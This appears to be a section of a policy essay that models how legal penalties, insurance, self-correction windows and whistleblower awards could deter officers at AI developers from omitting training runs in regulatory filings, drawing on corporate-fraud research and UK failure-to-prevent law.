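The best estimate of how often corporate fraud comes out relies on an accident. When Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed, about a fifth of large US public companies had to find a new one. New auditors, journalists and investors betting on a fall in the share price all had reason to examine those companies closely. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, looked at frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came out later. They compared Andersen's former clients with other companies:

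$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{share of other companies exposed}}{\text{share of former Andersen clients exposed}}$$

If fraud is found at 1% of the other companies and 3% of the former Andersen clients, the usual detection rate is one in three. The study's best estimate is also 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. Estimates range from 29% to 52%, depending on the measure of misconduct.

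The method assumes that fraud had been equally common in both groups. The researchers checked eight measures and found no sign that Andersen's clients had been worse, although Enron gives some reason for doubt. The method also assumes that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among those clients. The scrutiny almost certainly missed some, so the true detection rate is probably lower than a third. Many of the "frauds" are allegations that companies settled without anyone proving intent in court.

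Omitted training runs are probably much harder to find than errors in a listed company's accounts. Auditors examine those accounts every year, and lawyers search the company's reports for errors whenever the share price drops sharply. No outsider has a comparable reason to look for a half-hour fine-tuning job. A regulator could estimate the share of omissions that come to light by searching the records of a few randomly chosen developers without warning and comparing the omissions it finds with those that surface elsewhere. Andersen's collapse allowed a similar comparison by accident. The estimate would be rough because there are so few frontier developers.

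We can't fill in the rest of the formula by combining figures from finance that cover different groups. A third of frauds come out, and 28% of the managers in the study by Karpoff, Lee and Martin faced criminal charges. Multiplying the two gives about 9%, but that isn't a sound estimate of the share of dishonest managers who should expect charges. The 28% applies only to people whom the authorities had already identified in an enforcement action, and many exposed frauds never lead to one. Dyck and colleagues note that from 2001 to 2014 the SEC published an average of 54 accounting enforcement releases a year, while investors filed 220 class actions.

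### The three missing runs

The next table therefore uses invented figures. It counts a conviction as a $20 million loss to the officer, including prison, lost earnings and damaged reputation. Only a team lead knew about run B, and nobody in management knew about run C, the contractor's run, so for these runs the officer decides only whether to look. The gain from not looking is the trouble and delay avoided, and the calculation needs an extra factor for the chance that there is something to find.

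| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the officer decides | Whether to hide a failed attempt | Whether to search the teams' records | Whether to question contractors |
| Chance that such a run exists | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of discovery (*d*) | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Chance of proving knowledge (*k*) | 50% | 1% | About zero |
| Chance of punishment (*s*) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Loss if punished (*L*) | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
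| **Expected loss** | **$500,000** | **$2,000** | **About zero** |
| Gain (*G*) | $300,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

On these assumptions, the threat deters the officer from hiding run A, but only if they believe the chance of discovery is above 6%. Below that, the gain exceeds the expected loss. The chance of discovery could change the answer for run A more than any other input, because it could in principle rise tenfold, whereas perfect proof of knowledge or certain punishment would each only double the expected loss.

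Delay also weakens the threat. In November 2026, the Serious Fraud Office announced charges over an investment firm that failed in 2019 (*SFO charges eight over London Capital & Finance collapse*, 2026). If the officer discounts future losses by 10% a year, a $20 million loss seven years away feels like about $10 million today. The expected loss from hiding run A then falls to roughly $260,000, which is no longer enough to deter the officer.

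For run B, the chance of proving knowledge makes the biggest difference. The 1% figure for that chance allows for a finding of wilful blindness or a mistaken conviction. Increasing the penalty barely helps, because the officer would have to see a conviction as a loss of more than $100 million before a search was worth $10,000 of trouble. A longer sentence makes no difference for run C, because the chance of conviction is zero.

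If the officer asks for a signed list of jobs, the team lead must weigh the risk of leaving out run B much as the officer weighs the risk of leaving out run A. But someone has to require the officer to ask for that list.

### Liability without proof of knowledge

A legislature could punish officers who fail to make reasonable inquiries, or impose a civil penalty for an incomplete list whatever the officers knew. The table below adds each rule to the criminal offence. It assumes that an officer punished for failing to inquire would lose $2 million, with a 60% chance that the regulator could prove the failure and a 50% chance of punishment. The civil penalty is $1 million, with an 80% chance of punishment. "Better detection" raises the chance of discovery to 30% for runs A and B and 10% for run C.

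| Rules in force | Run A: expected loss | Run B: expected loss | Run C: expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal offence only | $500,000 | $2,000 | About zero |
| Conviction costs the officer 50% more | $750,000 | $3,000 | About zero |
| Duty of reasonable inquiry | $500,000 | $14,000 | $2,400 |
| Civil penalty without proof of knowledge | $580,000 | $18,000 | $3,200 |
| Better detection | $1.5 million | $6,000 | About zero |
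| Duty of inquiry and better detection | $1.5 million | $42,000 | $12,000 |
| Civil penalty and better detection | $1.74 million | $54,000 | $16,000 |

To deter the officer, the expected penalty must still exceed the gain, which is $300,000 for run A and $10,000 for each of the other two runs. Only the last two combinations meet that condition for all three runs. A $1 million fine gives the officer a stronger reason to look for run B than a conviction that costs 20 times as much, because the regulator doesn't have to prove what the officer knew to impose the fine.

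Under the duty to inquire, an officer who makes a proper inquiry but still misses run B owes nothing, whereas under the civil penalty the officer pays for whatever the search misses. If searches find 85% of missing runs, searching for run B saves the officer, on average, $13,600 of the $16,000 that the penalty adds. A careful officer still faces the other $2,400 through bad luck, which seems harsh for a personal fine. The penalty is easier to justify against the company, which profits from the model and can pay for better records.

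A penalty for any missing run would also make officers more likely to pad the list with trivial jobs. The regulator could keep a padded list usable by requiring a standard electronic format, with a mark on every run that used data about the removed subject or produced a model still in storage.

Another advantage of the duty of inquiry over criminal liability is that it gives the officer a reason to keep records. If an offence requires knowledge, prosecutors can use a dated message about run A as evidence. If the company discourages such messages and the chance of proving knowledge falls from 50% to 20%, the expected loss from hiding run A drops to $200,000, which is less than the gain from hiding it. Under a duty of inquiry, the officer's defence consists of records, so they would want to put every question to the team leads in writing. A statute can strengthen this incentive by making it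 a violation to keep no run register.

There is little evidence that a duty of inquiry changes executives' behavior. British regulators have punished few senior managers under a similar standard, although Australian bank executives said that a comparable regime made them more diligent.

### Britain's failure-to-prevent offences

British law has another way to avoid proving what executives knew, which is to punish the organisation for failing to prevent a crime. Since 1 September 2025, a large organisation has been criminally liable if an employee, agent or other associated person commits a fraud intended to benefit it, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent this or it was reasonable to have none. EMM Legal's *Failure to prevent fraud* calls this "quasi-strict liability", because once prosecutors have proved the fraud, the organisation has to rely on its procedures as a defence.

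An AI version could make a developer liable when anyone working for it deliberately hides a run from the regulator. Prosecutors would have to prove that someone, such as the team lead behind run B, acted dishonestly, but not that any executive knew. The rule wouldn't cover run B if the lead had forgotten it. It would cover run C only if somebody at the contractor had concealed the run for the developer's benefit.

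The penalty falls on the company, so the officer's own expected loss doesn't change unless the board passes some of the penalty on to the officer. The rule gives the company an incentive to keep a register of its training runs by making the register cheaper than a conviction.

No results are available for fraud yet. Clifford Chance's *Failure to prevent fraud* (2026) found no publicised case in the offence's first year. That is unsurprising, since large fraud investigations take years. Older offences of the same type give a better idea of the pace:

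- **Tax evasion.** Parliament created the offence of failing to prevent the facilitation of tax evasion in 2017. The tax authority brought its first corporate prosecution on 11 August 2025, against the accountancy firm Bennett Verby and six individuals, according to Mayer Brown's *Eye on economic crime* (2025).
- **Bribery.** In May 2026 the manufacturer Ultra Electronics agreed to pay a £10 million penalty and £4.8 million in costs over contracts in Algeria. New Law Journal's *Failure to prevent bribery win for Serious Fraud Office* (2026) reports that the investigation took eight years.

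Ultra settled through a deferred prosecution agreement, in which a company accepts conditions and prosecutors suspend the charge. It was the first such agreement in five years and the 12th since they were introduced. With so few cases, punishment is unlikely. The offences may still have led companies to adopt better procedures, but the case counts aren't evidence of whether those procedures prevented any crime.

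Rules in force since 29 June 2026 also make it easier for prosecutors to treat a senior individual's crime as the company's own, whether or not the company was meant to benefit. Clifford Chance expects this alternative to be the easier route in many cases. It would suit run A, which a senior officer hid, but not run B.

### Who ends up paying?

A fine deters an officer only if the officer pays it. Suppose insurance or the company covers 90% of the $1 million civil penalty. The penalty then adds only $1,600 to the officer's expected loss for run B, down from $16,000, so searching is no longer worth the effort.

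Insurance for directors and officers does not indemnify executives whom a court has convicted, and Dyck and colleagues give this as the reason the cases they studied settled before a verdict. Insurance therefore weakens the threat of civil penalties more than the threat of criminal ones, and gives a guilty executive a reason to settle early. A statute could forbid developers to insure or reimburse the certifying officer for a penalty. Stock-exchange rules already forbid companies to compensate executives for bonuses they must repay.

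Recovering pay is a useful civil penalty for this reason. It takes money the officer has already received, and the amount rises with the officer's salary. If an officer had to repay $1 million whenever a run turned out to be missing, the effect would match the civil penalty in the table. But repayment can't exceed what the officer earned, and a regulator can leave such a rule unused, as the SEC's slowness to use its own repayment power shows.

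The Institute for Law and AI argues that developers should be required to carry liability insurance, because insurers would then have their own capital at stake when they assess a developer's risks. An insurer that might have to pay for the effects of run C would have a reason to ask about contractors. The law could require this insurance for the developer while prohibiting insurance that covers the signer's personal penalty.

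An officer could also be punished for someone else's conduct. A company could choose a signer with little authority, pay them well for taking the risk, and dismiss them if an undisclosed run was discovered. Rules on leniency can encourage this. Clifford Chance notes that official guidance stresses how companies benefit from telling investigators what role individuals played. Such disclosures help prosecutors catch guilty managers, but the benefits also give a company a reason to blame whoever signed.

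The law can reduce scapegoating by naming the post that must sign, such as the head of training infrastructure. The person in that post should also have the power to stop a run and the right to refuse to sign without losing their job. Signers who leave the company need continued access to the records, or they may be unable to show that they made a proper inquiry.

### A chance to correct the list

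Suppose the officer learns about run B two months after signing. Under the $1 million civil penalty, reporting it brings an expected loss of $800,000. If hiding a known error is a crime, staying silent brings an expected loss of $580,000, the same as with run A. Staying silent has the lower expected loss, so the penalty that encouraged the officer to search now discourages them from correcting the list.

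An officer who finds an omitted run after signing may stay silent if reporting it brings a penalty. A penalty-free correction window of, say, 30 days solves this by making reporting plainly the better choice. SB 1047 would have given developers 30 days to report one kind of mistake, but it never became law, so the provision was never tested.

An officer could leave out run A on purpose and correct the list only if somebody starts asking questions. The exemption should therefore cover only runs that the officer didn't know about when signing, and it should end once the regulator has opened an inquiry or received a tip. Proof of knowledge matters again here, but only for deciding who gets an exemption.

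British practice shows why the benefit of self-reporting needs to be predictable. Ultra Electronics reported itself for suspected corruption in 2018, as the law firm Trowers & Hamlins notes, and waited until 2026 for the outcome. Clifford Chance thinks the June 2026 changes may make the decision to report harder, because deferred prosecution agreements are available only for certain economic crimes. The Serious Fraud Office has tried to make reporting more attractive. It updated its *SFO Cooperation Guidance* (2025) on 13 October 2026, and Law360's *SFO Opens Direct Line To Speed Corporate Self-Reporting* reports that company boards can now contact the office's head of legal services directly to speed up settlement talks. It is too early to tell whether more companies will come forward. For a list of training runs, a fixed exemption in the statute would be simpler than a negotiation.

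### Paying and protecting whistleblowers

Whistleblowers raise the chance of discovery, which is the factor in deterrence with the most room to increase. They matter most for runs that may not appear in any of the developer's logs, such as run C.

The United States has paid for tips about securities violations since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. An informant whose original information leads to sanctions above $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected, and the SEC has paid out more than $2 billion. These payouts are good evidence that tips help to build cases, but they don't show how many frauds the scheme prevented.

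Britain has been slower to pay whistleblowers. In October 2026 the government said it would press ahead with plans to pay for intelligence about misconduct, according to Law360. Law360's *Whistleblower Plan Looms Over Search For Next SFO Chief* describes the reforms as controversial and still under consideration.

A percentage of the penalty may be the wrong way to set whistleblower awards in AI. If the penalty for an omitted run is $1 million, a 20% award is $200,000. An engineer at a leading developer could lose far more than that in salary and shares by being identified. A fixed minimum award and compensation for lost shares would help. Whistleblower protection also has to cover contractors, whom California's SB 53 leaves out.

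Awards also give employees a reason to delay reporting an omission. An engineer who notices that run B is missing from the draft could tell the officer, who would add it, or wait until the officer signs and then claim a share of the penalty. The regulator could discourage waiting by paying the same award to employees who first raised the omission inside the company. An employee who reports an omission before the officer signs should lose nothing if the company then corrects it.

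Whistleblowers can't replace access logs, because engineers can't report a run they never heard of, and a whistleblower award wouldn't motivate an AI agent to report a run it started.

### Officers and runs abroad

All the designs that punish a person depend on authorities being able to reach that person. If the officer lives in a country that won't extradite them, the chance of punishment falls close to zero, and so does the expected loss, however good the detection. Training can also take place abroad, and a regulator that can't inspect a foreign contractor's computers or question its staff is less likely to discover run C.

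A removal order could require a certifying officer who lives within the regulator's jurisdiction. But a foreign developer might then hire a local signer who has no control over training, which recreates the scapegoat problem. The order should also require a signature from the person who controls training, even if a court could never punish them, because their false statement would still be a reason to reject the filing.

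Rejecting the filing may be the stronger threat. Without arresting anyone, the regulator could keep the model out of service in its own market until it receives a complete list, and withdraw permission if a run later proves to be missing. For run A, this would also reduce the gain from leaving it out, because a bonus for returning the model to service early is worth less if the model may have to come out again. The threat works only on developers that want to sell in that market, and a developer that has published its model's parameters can't recall the copies others have downloaded.
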